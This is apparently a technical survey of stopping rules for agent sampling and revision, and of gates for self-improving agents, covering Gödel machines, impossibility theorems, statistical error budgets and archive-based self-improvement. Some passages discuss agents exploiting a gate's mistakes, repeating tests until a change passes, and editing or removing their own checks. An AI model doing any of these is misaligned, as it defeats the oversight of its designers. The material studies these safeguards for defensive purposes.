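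The check from the example shows how this produces a limit. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a success rate of one in five, and half are hard, with a success rate of one in fifty. Suppose also that accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The average value of a try is then the chance of accepting a right answer minus twice the chance of accepting a wrong one, which is 0.19 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.11 on an easy task and 0.019 − 2 × 0.049 = −0.079 on a hard one. If the agent doesn't know which kind of task it has, its first try is worth about 0.016 on average, so it should try. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and after two rejections another try does more harm than good on average. The agent should then stop and report that it has no answer.

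Later work uses this limit for planning. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) relates a sampling method's shortfall to the check's errors and to which answers the model can generate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer. If a single try is accepted with probability s, and is both correct and accepted with probability a, then the chance after N tries is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N). The first factor is the 83% or 28% from the example, and the second is the chance that the check has accepted at least one try.

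If the agent has no way to rank accepted answers, a second one is no more likely to be right than the first. Iyengar found that stopping each coding task at its first accepted answer gave about the same success rate as using the full allowance, while using 5% to 25% less. Giving the savings to unsolved tasks raised the success rate by only 0.56 percentage points on average, because most of these tasks were too hard for any of the models tested.

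Asking more judges can also fail to help. Iyengar shows that if a majority vote raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers, a smaller share of the accepted answers will be right. On mathematics problems, at least six of eight model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using nine votes instead of one raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right ones by 2.6%, but barely changed the final result. On difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine votes improved the final result by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 candidate answers.

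A designer also has to measure the check's reliability again whenever the model changes. Iyengar found that the original tests of one coding benchmark passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, because a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so its accepted answers can still be right more often even though its mistakes are harder to catch.

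### When failures are a reason to give up

Under Weitzman's rule, an agent that knows its odds never gives up, because fifty poor draws don't change the odds of the next one. An agent that doesn't know its success rate learns from each failure. If it starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after k failures its chance of success on the next try is 1/(k + 2). Suppose the check is perfect, a right answer is worth 1 and a try costs 0.02. After 49 failures, the chance has fallen to 1/51, so a 50th try is no longer worth its cost.

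When an agent should stop searching depends heavily on how hard it initially expects the task to be. If its past record suggests that most tasks of this kind are either easy or impossible, it should give up much sooner, because a few failures are already evidence that the task is impossible.

When many tasks share one budget, each new try has to be assigned to one of them. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that one more try is most valuable on tasks of intermediate difficulty. If a task has success rate p and already has k tries assigned to it, the next try has probability p(1 − p)^k of being the first to succeed. With ten tries already assigned, this probability is 0.05% for a task with a success rate of one half, 3.5% for one with a rate of one in ten, and 0.1% for one with a rate of one in a thousand. Another try adds little on the easiest task because the first ten almost certainly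 solve it, and little on the hardest because any single try is very unlikely to succeed.

Many designers instead give the hardest tasks the most tries. Bae found that this works well if the budget is large enough to solve most tasks. On workloads where the model mostly fails, the best published rule of this type captured at most 13% of the possible improvement over an equal split, even when given the true success rates.

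To give up on the right tasks, an agent needs information about them. If it knows nothing that distinguishes the unsolved tasks, the best policy is to try each in turn. An agent given a related model's past results on the same tasks solved 27% of the hardest workload instead of 14%. Information that is easier to obtain, such as a model's rating of each task's difficulty, added at most 1.7 percentage points. The gain also almost disappeared when the check accepted 5% of wrong answers. Giving up selectively therefore suits recurring work, such as a regression test run on every new version of an agent, better than it suits new requests from users.

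### Stopping inside the model

In all these cases a program outside the model counts the attempts, but a model can also learn when to stop working on a single answer. In adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016, a neural network repeats its processing step on the same input. After each step it outputs a number between 0 and 1, and it stops when these numbers add up to nearly 1. Training penalises both errors and extra steps, so the network learns to take more steps where they reduce errors enough to outweigh the added penalty.

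PonderNet, published by DeepMind researchers in 2021, stops at random, with a probability that the network outputs at each step. Training minimises the average error over all the points at which the network might stop. It also keeps the stopping times close to a distribution chosen by the designer, such as a one in five chance of stopping at every step, which gives an average of five steps. In both designs the penalty for extra steps is fixed during training, so the network doesn't adjust if computing later becomes cheaper.

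Early exit applies a similar idea within a language model, which normally runs all its layers to produce each token. If an early layer gives a confident prediction, the program can skip the rest. Kalayci and colleagues mention AdaDecode, from 2025, as a method that speeds up generation this way without losing accuracy. It reduces the computation for each token but doesn't determine when the whole answer is finished.

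Deciding when to stop matters more in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These models can stop too early, at the first plausible answer, or continue after finding a right answer and either derive it again or replace it with a wrong one. If another page of working would raise the chance of a right answer from 90% to 91%, it is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than a hundred times the cost of the page.

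In Ding and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B did worse when its written reasoning was switched off. With the probabilities in the prompt, it matched the reference strategy in only 20% of the games of boxes, compared with 94% when it could reason first. On the factual questions, without the estimated probabilities, it looked up 97.7% of answers instead of 61.4%, and its average reward fell from 0.283 to 0.244. These experiments only switched reasoning on or off, so they don't show how much of the reasoning was useful.

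To avoid overlong reasoning, a program can interrupt the model at intervals, ask for a provisional answer and its confidence, and stop if the confidence is high enough. The earlier gap of 62 percentage points shows why it is dangerous to rely on the model's raw confidence. A reward model may not solve the problem either. Cinquin and colleagues found that its ratings had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier, so a program that abandons a line of reasoning early relies on the ratings when they are less predictive.

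### When successive drafts stop changing

In some agents, one model writes a draft, another criticises it, and the first rewrites it. Designers usually cap the number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tests a rule that ends the loop when the drafts stop changing in meaning. A small program turns each draft into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The loop stops when the distance between successive drafts' embeddings stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

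In one run, the distances after the first draft were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after the fourth draft instead of the sixth. On 60 questions that required combining facts from several passages, the loop used 38% fewer tokens with this rule than with a cap of six rounds. A model judge's ratings of the answers differed by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings were too noisy to rule out a small loss of quality.

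Simpler rules did at least as well on these questions. The table compares each rule with the cap of six rounds.

| Rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when drafts stop changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always stop after three drafts | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always return the first draft | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Also consult the judge and critic | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |

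The last rule required the fewest revisions of any adaptive rule but used the most tokens, because the judge had to rate every draft. Stopping only when the critic approved saved nothing, since every run reached the cap. The first drafts had the best average score, probably because most of these questions have short answers that a model can find in one attempt. Longer documents might benefit more from revision, but Shrivastava didn't test any.

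Always choosing the highest-rated draft would gain 0.115 over the cap of six rounds. Part of that gain is probably luck, because the same noisy judge both picked the best draft and measured how good it was. Still, an agent that already has a reliable score can return the best draft so far instead of the latest one, as Pandora does.

Drafts that stop changing are weak evidence of a right answer because they can all contain the same mistake, as can tests that an agent writes for itself. If the model and the critic both make the mistake of naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, every draft will name Sydney and the distance between drafts will be close to zero. Iyengar's judges also made overlapping mistakes, so asking again often repeated the error.

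A stable answer is weaker evidence of correctness when wrong answers also tend to become stable. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and that 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones stop changing within four rounds. A stable answer is then right 63% of the time, only slightly more often than the average answer. The distance between embeddings can also miss a change that matters, because replacing one figure in a long report may barely move its embedding, even if the report's main conclusion is that figure.

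A designer can still use stable drafts as a sign that further revision by the same models is unlikely to be worthwhile. The program should then record that the drafts stopped changing, not that the task is complete, and send the answer to any available independent check.

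## What a gate on self-changes can guarantee

A bad self-change can also spoil later changes, so a designer may want a gate that requires a mathematical proof that each change is useful.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a theoretical program with such a gate. Its initial software has two parts that run side by side. The problem solver acts in the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for useful changes to the software, including changes to itself.

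The proof searcher starts from axioms, statements it may assume without proof. They describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the machine's goal, such as maximizing expected reward over its remaining lifetime. They also include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, so the searcher can prove statements about an uncertain future.

A self-change takes four steps:

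1. The searcher writes a candidate program that would rewrite the software, and tries to build a proof about it.
2. The proof has to end in a *target theorem*, which states that running the rewrite at a given time has a higher utility than leaving the software as it is and continuing to search.
3. A checking routine confirms that the last line of the proof has this form and that the given time has not yet passed.
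4. The routine hands control to the rewrite, which may change almost everything, including the searcher, the axioms and the goal. The machine can adopt a new goal only if it has proved that doing so is better according to the old one.

The comparison in the second step is stricter than checking whether the new software beats the old. Suppose the machine earns 10 units an hour and has 1,000 hours left. It finds a rewrite that would earn 12 units an hour after a five-hour installation, during which the machine earns nothing. With no further changes, this rewrite is worth 11,940 units, compared with 10,000 for the old software. But suppose that another 100 hours of searching would produce a second rewrite that installs at once and earns 20 units an hour. Continuing to search is then worth 19,000 units. If the first rewrite deletes the proof searcher, it is still worth only 11,940, so the machine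 should not run it. If it keeps the searcher, it is worth 19,100 (100 hours at 12 and 895 hours at 20), so the machine should run it if it can prove that doing so is worth more than continuing to search. The proof doesn't require calculating the exact values.

Schmidhuber derives a *global optimality theorem* from this rule. If the axioms don't contradict one another, any rewrite the machine carries out has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different rewrite later. The proof is short because the target theorem already compares the rewrite with everything that further searching could produce. "Globally optimal" is a narrower claim than it sounds, because the new software may be far from the best possible program, and the machine may never find a rewrite.

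The guarantee also requires the axioms to be true of the real machine, and consistent axioms can be false. If an axiom describes a memory chip as free of errors and the chip is faulty, the machine can prove that a rewrite is useful and then do worse by running it. Schmidhuber suggests describing the hardware with probabilities instead, but the proofs then depend on the accuracy of those probabilities.

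The same rule can end the series of self-changes. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the best policy is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible. Once the machine has proved that further searching isn't worthwhile there, it may delete its proof searcher. This resembles Pandora's decision to leave the remaining boxes closed, except that the machine needs a proof.

The machine may also search forever without finding a usable proof. There may be no useful rewrite, or the axioms may be too weak to prove a useful rewrite's value, as Gödel's incompleteness theorem allows. A proof may also exist but take longer to find than the machine's lifetime. The searcher uses a form of Levin search, and as with any proof search, you can't tell from a long run without a result which case applies. The problem solver keeps working during the search, so the machine loses only the resources the search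 uses.

Schmidhuber argues that this limitation shouldn't worry anyone, because humans can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. That is true of people who insist on a proof, but engineers often adopt a change because it did well in tests. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, note that practical systems modelled on the Gödel machine have replaced its proofs with statistical estimates.

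Another proposal is to move to a stronger set of axioms whenever the present set can't settle whether a change is useful. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) develops a theory of such successor systems, in which each one still has undecidable statements of its own. The old axioms also can't prove a new axiom that goes beyond them, so the machine would have to adopt it without the kind of proof it requires for every other change.

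### Why no gate is always right

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines what any automatic gate could guarantee, whether it relies on proofs, tests or a reviewing model. The paper represents each version of an agent as a program. The *true score* J(p) measures how good program p is over all its behaviour, and it may be impossible to compute. A gate V takes the incumbent p and a candidate q. It always halts, returning V(p, q) = 1 to accept the candidate or 0 to reject it.

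- A gate is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements: whenever V(p, q) = 1, J(q) > J(p).
- A gate is *complete* if it accepts every real improvement: whenever J(q) > J(p), V(p, q) = 1.

A gate can easily be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that no gate that always halts is both sound and complete for all programs.

The proof uses a very simple score. Let J(p) = 1 if p halts and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and let J(p) = 0 otherwise. Take an incumbent p that halts and outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. For any gate V, the candidate q runs V(p, q), the gate's own test of q, and then does the following:

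- If V(p, q) = 1, q outputs 0. Then J(q) = 0, so the gate has accepted a change that is no improvement and isn't sound.
- If V(p, q) = 0, q outputs 1. Then J(q) = 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement and isn't complete.

There is no third case, because the gate always ends. The proof about the halting problem uses the same trick.

The program q has to run the gate on its own text, which doesn't exist until q is written. *Kleene's recursion theorem* solves this problem. For any procedure f that always ends and turns one program text into another, there is a program q that behaves exactly like f(q). Here, f takes a text e and returns the program "run V(p, e) and output the opposite". The resulting q behaves like "run V(p, q) and output the opposite", as the proof requires.

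An English instruction shows how a text can reproduce itself without containing a full copy of itself:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints it again in full. A program can likewise produce its own text from a stored template and a rule for filling it in, and can then pass that text to the gate.

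Moser and colleagues extend the argument from the simple score to any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as at least two programs score differently. The candidate then behaves like the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts it and like the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects it.

### Searching for one improvement, and flipping coins

An agent needs only one good change to take its next step, so it doesn't need a correct verdict on every change. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a *searcher*, a procedure that reads the incumbent and the code of the program that generates proposals. It always ends, either returning one of the proposals or reporting that it found no improvement. A good searcher would return only real improvements, and would always return one if the list of proposals contained any.

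Theorem 2 shows that no searcher does this for every generator. For any given searcher, take a generator that proposes a program q first and then only the incumbent p, which scores 0. The program q runs the searcher on this same generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher picked q and 1 if it didn't. If the searcher picks q, then q scores 0 and isn't an improvement. If the searcher doesn't pick q, then q scores 1 and is the only improvement on the list, but the searcher has reported nothing or returned p. The construction again relies on the recursion theorem, which here gives the generator its own code.

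Theorem 1 also rules out a gate that uses coin flips, if the gate halts on every sequence of flips and errs on each pair of programs with probability at most one third. Such a gate makes a bounded number of flips on any given pair, so a deterministic program could run it on every possible sequence (1,024 sequences for ten flips) and take the majority verdict. That verdict would be correct for every pair, so the deterministic program would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 shows is impossible.

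Proposition 1 covers gates that keep their error rate low on *every* pair. A gate may still be right about almost all the changes an agent actually proposes, and statistical gates are designed to do this.

Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to construct the candidate change that defeats it, but that change still exists. Moser and colleagues add that an agent may learn to predict a hidden gate from its past verdicts. Their theorems apply only to computable procedures, so they don't cover a gate that consults a person, though this doesn't show that people would judge every change correctly.

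### What a time limit restores

The guarantees hold again if the gate compares candidates by a *bounded score*, which measures how well a version does in a test of fixed length. In the simple example, the bounded score is 1 if the program outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. Theorem 3 also limits the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. A searcher can then test the incumbent, generate and test the proposals one by one, and return the first that scores higher than the incumbent. This search always ends, returns only changes that raise the bounded score, and finds one if the proposals generated in time include one.

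For example, if the searcher tests 20 proposals, with limits of ten minutes to generate each and an hour to test each, the search takes at most 24 hours and 20 minutes, including an hour to test the incumbent. The searcher can calculate longer limits for a more complicated agent, as long as it settles them before it starts testing.

The earlier trick now fails because the candidate has to run the searcher. The searcher may spend T steps on each proposal, so a candidate that runs it needs more than T steps and can't finish its test in time. Its bounded score is 0, and the searcher correctly rejects it.

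*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies gates that decide whether a program obeys a rule, such as never performing a forbidden operation. A time limit makes every such rule checkable, but any checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs, so there may be no quicker way to check them than running the test in full.

For agents that act in an environment, Moser and colleagues must also assume that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds and a limit on computation per round, and that the checker can compute the exact probabilities and rewards. The checker can then average the reward over every possible sequence of events. With ten possible observations per round and 20 rounds, there are up to 10^20 sequences, so a practical gate has to test a sample of them and risk being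 wrong.

### A rising test score with falling performance

A gate that relies on the bounded score can still make mistakes over a series of changes. In Proposition 2, the true score is now the number of tasks that a program eventually solves, and the bounded score is the number it solves within the time limit. The proposition describes a series in which every accepted change raises the bounded score and lowers the true score.

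Suppose the original version of an agent can solve all six of its tasks, but none within the time limit. Each change makes the agent fast at one task but unable to solve another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After change 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After change 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
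| After change 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each approval is correct by the gate's standard, because one more task finishes within the limit. The gate can't detect the loss, because the abandoned task already counted as a failure before the change. This can happen without the agent deceiving the gate, and none of the programs refers to itself.

A gate could distinguish wrong answers from unfinished ones and reject any change that turns an unfinished task into a wrong answer. This rule would reject all three changes in the table. But if the new version ran forever on the abandoned task instead of giving a wrong answer, the task would look unfinished before and after the change, so this rule wouldn't catch the loss. A longer test would expose the loss in either case. Moser and colleagues recommend a fixed time limit for routine checks and an occasional longer test. The longer test should include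 earlier versions, because a score of three out of six doesn't show that the original could solve all six.

The construction also gives two guarantees. First, the true score is never below the bounded score, because the agent can solve any task it has solved within the limit. If the original version has a true score of 40 out of 100 and a later version solves 50 tasks within the limit, the later version must have a higher true score, whatever happened in between. Second, a gate with 100 tasks can accept at most 100 changes, because each accepted change must raise the bounded score by at least one task. The agent can still generate any number of rejected proposals, so those need a separate limit.

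Both guarantees depend on the test containing the tasks that matter. If the test is only a sample of those tasks, an agent can memorise its answers and get worse at everything else. The proposition also doesn't show how often real agents trade slow successes for fast ones. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly the loss can grow when an agent adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

### What the impossibility results leave open

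Moser and colleagues say that their proof tools are classical and that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add an explicit candidate that defeats a given gate, the result about searchers, and the conditions under which guarantees become possible again.

Theorem 1 shows that every gate is wrong about some pair of programs, but the pair may differ from gate to gate. Suppose a sound gate rejects the candidate q from the proof. Anyone can then run q, wait while it runs the gate, and see it output 1. A second gate that allows for this extra time can accept q correctly, though it will be wrong about another candidate. A designer may therefore well be able to find out whether a particular change to a particular agent is an improvement.

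A gate can also be sound if it may reject good changes. The Gödel machine's gate is of this kind, and is sound as long as its axioms prove only true statements. Moser and colleagues prove that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. A program can list every pair the gate could accept by going through all possible proofs. But no program can list exactly the pairs that are real improvements, because it would have to confirm that the incumbent never outputs 1, and an incumbent that is still running could later output 1. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of acceptable pairs would produce exactly the list that no program can produce.

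With the simple score, these misses occur when the incumbent runs forever. If the incumbent has halted with a 0, the number of steps a candidate takes to output 1 is sufficient proof of improvement. Improvement is harder to prove for scores that cover infinitely many inputs, because no finite number of runs shows that the candidate is right on all of them.

The defeating programs also seem to be rare unless somebody looks for them. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat the checker, and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is only mildly reassuring for a gate on self-changes, because an agent's proposals aren't random. If the agent benefits whenever the gate accepts a change, training or repeated attempts can favour changes that exploit the gate's mistakes.

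A gate doesn't have to classify every program. Pérez-Acle suggests naming the programs it must admit and those it must refuse, then looking for a checkable set that contains all of the first group and none of the second. For a self-improving agent, the gate might have to accept any change that lets the agent solve ten more test tasks within the time limit and breaks nothing, and refuse any change that fails a required safety test. It could accept or refuse any other change.

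### Stronger claims about self-certification

Other preprints from 2026 draw broader conclusions from the same classical theorems. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a set of tasks, their frequencies, a performance measure and a resource budget. Majumdar argues that no procedure can correctly certify AGI for all agents, and that self-improvement schemes in which an agent certifies its own generality are therefore "ill-posed".

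The proof applies Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever. Majumdar's agents must stay within a fixed budget, so a checker could run any of them to the end of any given task. An infinite set of tasks might make the question undecidable again, but that would need a separate argument. Even if Majumdar's result holds, it rules out only a procedure that judges every agent correctly. A self-improving agent needs verdicts only on its own candidates, and it can reject the ones it can't judge.

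The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that no algorithm can determine in general whether a certified safety property will survive a system's next self-change, so only systems that have stopped evolving can remain certified. Gumbau Mezquita says that the undecidability result reduces to Rice's theorem, and accepts that one fixed, finite system can be verified.

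Designers can guarantee some of a self-changing agent's behavior by restricting what it can change. Suppose an agent can rewrite all its planning code, but each of its commands has to pass through a fixed filter that it can't edit. The filter allows only commands from a short list, none of which can delete a file. A single proof about the filter then shows that the agent will never delete a file, however much its planning changes. The filter can be a simple program, although Gumbau Mezquita argues that any adequate supervisor of a general system must itself be general.

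Gumbau Mezquita treats containment measures like this filter as sacrifices, some of which give up generality. This is more plausible if a general system is defined as one that may rewrite itself without restriction, but then the claim doesn't apply to a self-improving agent with some fixed parts.

Zhang and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to show that improvement is undecidable in general, and like Moser and colleagues, they avoid the problem with a test of fixed length. They then claim that no safety rule in an agent's own code is secure, because a series of self-changes can turn the agent into any possible program. Their proof doesn't establish this for a given agent, because it replaces the agent's evaluation procedure with one that accepts everything and its modification procedure with one that tries every option in turn. By their definitions, an agent's code determines its next version,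 so each agent has only one possible series of changes. An agent whose code always returns itself unchanged will never become another program, and a correct gate that protects itself and the safety rule could hold indefinitely.

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping safety rules where the agent has no write access. That advice is sensible even though the proof fails, because a gate inside the agent's code may contain a mistake that lets it accept a change that removes the gate.

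## Accepting self-changes on statistical evidence and ending the series

The program in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* ignores any improvement that it can't prove useful. Practical systems instead test each change on a sample of tasks, and the simplest rule is to keep every change that raises the score. Under this rule, an agent that tries many changes will adopt some that don't help and some that make it worse.

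On a test of 100 tasks, the two versions might get different results on about 20. If the change has no effect, the candidate still scores higher in about 46% of such tests. If the change lowers the true success rate by two percentage points, the candidate scores higher in about 29%. An agent that adopts every candidate that scores higher will almost certainly adopt at least one of ten changes that have no effect.

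Stopping the test when the score looks good makes an agent more likely to adopt a change that has no effect. With such a change, each task on which the two versions get different results is a coin flip. After 20 of these tasks, the candidate is ahead 41% of the time. If the agent instead checks the score after each of those 20 tasks and stops as soon as the candidate is ahead, it adopts the change 82% of the time.

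Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured the problem in language-model agents that edited their own prompts, memory and workflows for 30 rounds. They ran each combination of two models and three benchmarks five times. When the gate accepted every change that scored higher, 45.59% of the accepted changes were no improvement on average. The agents still ended well above their starting scores, because the good changes outweighed the bad ones.

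### An error budget for the whole series

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which they revised in 2026, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. Their gate limits the probability that the series *ever* accepts a change that is no improvement. The designer sets this limit, δ, at 5% for example, and the gate divides it among the attempts:

1. The agent proposes changes and may screen them on development tasks.
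2. The agent selects one candidate. The gate then freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the method of testing.
3. The gate opens a numbered attempt and reserves part of the error budget for it before seeing any result.
4. The gate runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks and compares them task by task. It installs the candidate only if the evidence reaches the threshold for this attempt.
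5. The gate records the outcome and the budget used, including for attempts that failed or broke off. The next proposals start from whichever version is now installed.

The numbering must include failed attempts, because otherwise an agent could repeat the test until a useless change passed by chance. For the same reason, restarting the program must not reset the numbering. The agent must also be unable to edit the gate or its records.

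The gate can measure evidence as the winnings from a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fixed share of the current stake, say 20%, on the candidate in each comparison. The stake grows by 20% if only the candidate solves the task, shrinks by 20% if only the incumbent does, and otherwise stays the same. When the candidate is no better, these bets are fair at best, so the average stake never rises above 1. The stake can therefore reach 40 in at most one series in 40, since a higher rate would push the average above 1. This limit holds however often the gate checks the stake, so the gate may stop and accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 40, which would happen within 21 wins if there were no losses.

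An attempt with error allowance α requires a stake of 1/α. One of Wu and colleagues' schedules gives attempt k an allowance of δ/[k(k + 1)]. The allowances for the first K attempts add up to δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)], which is below δ for every K. The table uses δ = 0.05.

| Attempt | Error allowance | Evidence required | Paired results to confirm a gain of 0.05 | Paired results to confirm a gain of 0.01 |
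|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 8,100 | 203,000 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 9,600 | 239,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 13,100 | 327,000 |
| 40 | 0.003% | 32,800 | 16,200 | 404,000 |

The last two columns apply to a simpler test, which fixes the number of results in advance. For a true gain μ and a probability β of missing it, Wu and colleagues show that this test needs no more than about

n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

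paired results. The table uses β = 0.2, an 80% chance of confirming a real gain. At the first attempt, the two square roots are 1.92 and 1.27, so the squared sum is about 10.2. Doubling it and dividing by 0.05² gives about 8,100.

The size of the gain affects the required sample much more than the number of earlier attempts does. Moving from the first attempt to the tenth adds about 60% to the sample, while cutting the gain to a fifth multiplies it by 25. The bound is conservative because it allows for versions that disagree on every task. If they disagree on only 20% of tasks, an ordinary paired test at the first attempt needs roughly 630 results for a gain of 0.05 and 15,700 for a gain of 0.01, still about 25 times as many.

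Self-changes tend to stop justifying the testing they need before the agent runs out of improvements. An agent that already solves 95% of its tasks can gain at most 5 percentage points, probably in small steps. Each step adds less than the earlier ones and needs a larger test to detect.

### What the error budget saves and loses

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that estimates areas under curves. Each self-change altered the number of intervals the program used, and the program's score was the share of 36 problems it solved within a set tolerance. They could calculate the true effect of every change, so they knew which acceptances were mistakes. They ran 2,000 series of 40 rounds each. The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.001.

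| Gate | Series with at least one non-improving change | Final success rate | Paired results per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short screening test only (8 tasks) | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate test at the 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test under the shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Screening alone accepted a harmful change in that 76.5% of series, but it used about a ninth of the testing and its final success rate was less than two percentage points lower. The separate tests did as well as the shared budget and used fewer results, so this experiment doesn't show that sharing a budget across the series is worthwhile. At a stricter tolerance, screening alone made no mistakes.

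A second experiment shows that tests with a shared budget can miss many improvements. It simulated series of changes in which some helped, some did nothing and some did harm, and each test could use at most 512 noisy results. When the largest possible gain was 0.10, sharing the budget reduced the average number of improvements accepted per series from 1.30 with separate tests to 0.32, and the total gain from 0.121 to 0.031. It also reduced the proportion of series with a mistaken acceptance from 3.95% to 0.15%, but nearly all the mistakes it avoided were acceptances of changes with no effect, which do little damage.

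By the tenth attempt, a test using the shared budget had only a 4.6% chance of confirming a gain of 0.10. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test with the same error allowance and 512 results could raise that chance above 14.6%. A long run of rejections at that stage is therefore weak evidence that the agent has no improvements left to find.

They also used the gate while training an image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, beat the incumbent on 3,941 of 25,000 sampled images and lost on 954, so the gate installed it. The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better in development, but it won on 401 images and lost on 405, so the gate kept the incumbent. The series ended there because the researchers had capped it at two attempts. By then it had used two thirds of its 5% error budget. One run with two attempts can't show how often the gate would err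 in a long series of training runs.

### Gates that tolerate some bad changes

With small test sets, a shared error budget can block almost every change. Gao and colleagues compared five gates in their agent experiments, using 200 test examples to decide on changes and 300 others to measure the results. One gate was the betting test from *PACE* (2026), which limits errors in each round separately. Two others used Wu and colleagues' method of sharing an error budget. The table shows results averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

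| Gate | Gain in percentage points | Share of accepted changes that were no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Shared budget, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% |
| Shared budget, Bernstein test | 0 | None accepted |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The two gates with a shared budget accepted a total of three changes across all the runs. The sample size explains much of this. With 200 paired results and the allowances in the earlier table, a Hoeffding test, the type of test the sample-size formula is based on, accepts a candidate on the first attempt only if its score is more than 19 points higher.

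Gao and colleagues' own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting even one bad change. Each acceptance makes the next test easier to pass, because one mistake among ten acceptances is a smaller share than one among two. A language model also assigns more of the error budget to candidates that look promising.

TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. In these experiments, the guarantee was only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes would lower the true score by ten points or more, with no limit on how many could cause smaller losses. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reused test examples, and Gao and colleagues have no way to calculate the right size of that correction from data.

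Small permitted losses can add up. If each update may be up to one point worse than the version it replaces, ten updates can lose ten points even though every approval followed the rules. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem, which they called "bio-creep", in 2021 for medical software that updates its prediction model. A gate can guard against it by also comparing each candidate with an older approved version. Feng and colleagues also noticed that a gate becomes less able to approve good updates as it uses up its error budget. Wu and colleagues applied such a budget to self-improving programs four years later.

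### Keeping an archive instead of one incumbent

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of the problem by keeping almost every version in an archive. The system starts with one coding agent built on a fixed language model. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

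When later rounds can build on other versions, a bad change does limited damage and can even be useful. In a run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both.

To save money, the system tests each new version on ten tasks, adds 50 if the version passes, and adds another 140 only for the strongest versions. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to choose among versions, the rise was larger, from 14.0% to 38.0%. Some of the extra gain is probably luck, because the version that scores highest on a small test was often lucky.

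Zhang, Hu and colleagues ended these runs after 80 rounds, a number they had fixed in advance. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. They leave open whether a longer run would have produced larger gains.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve, so the score alone isn't enough to decide when to end the series. Even when the best score has stopped rising, a version with a mediocre score may still produce good descendants.

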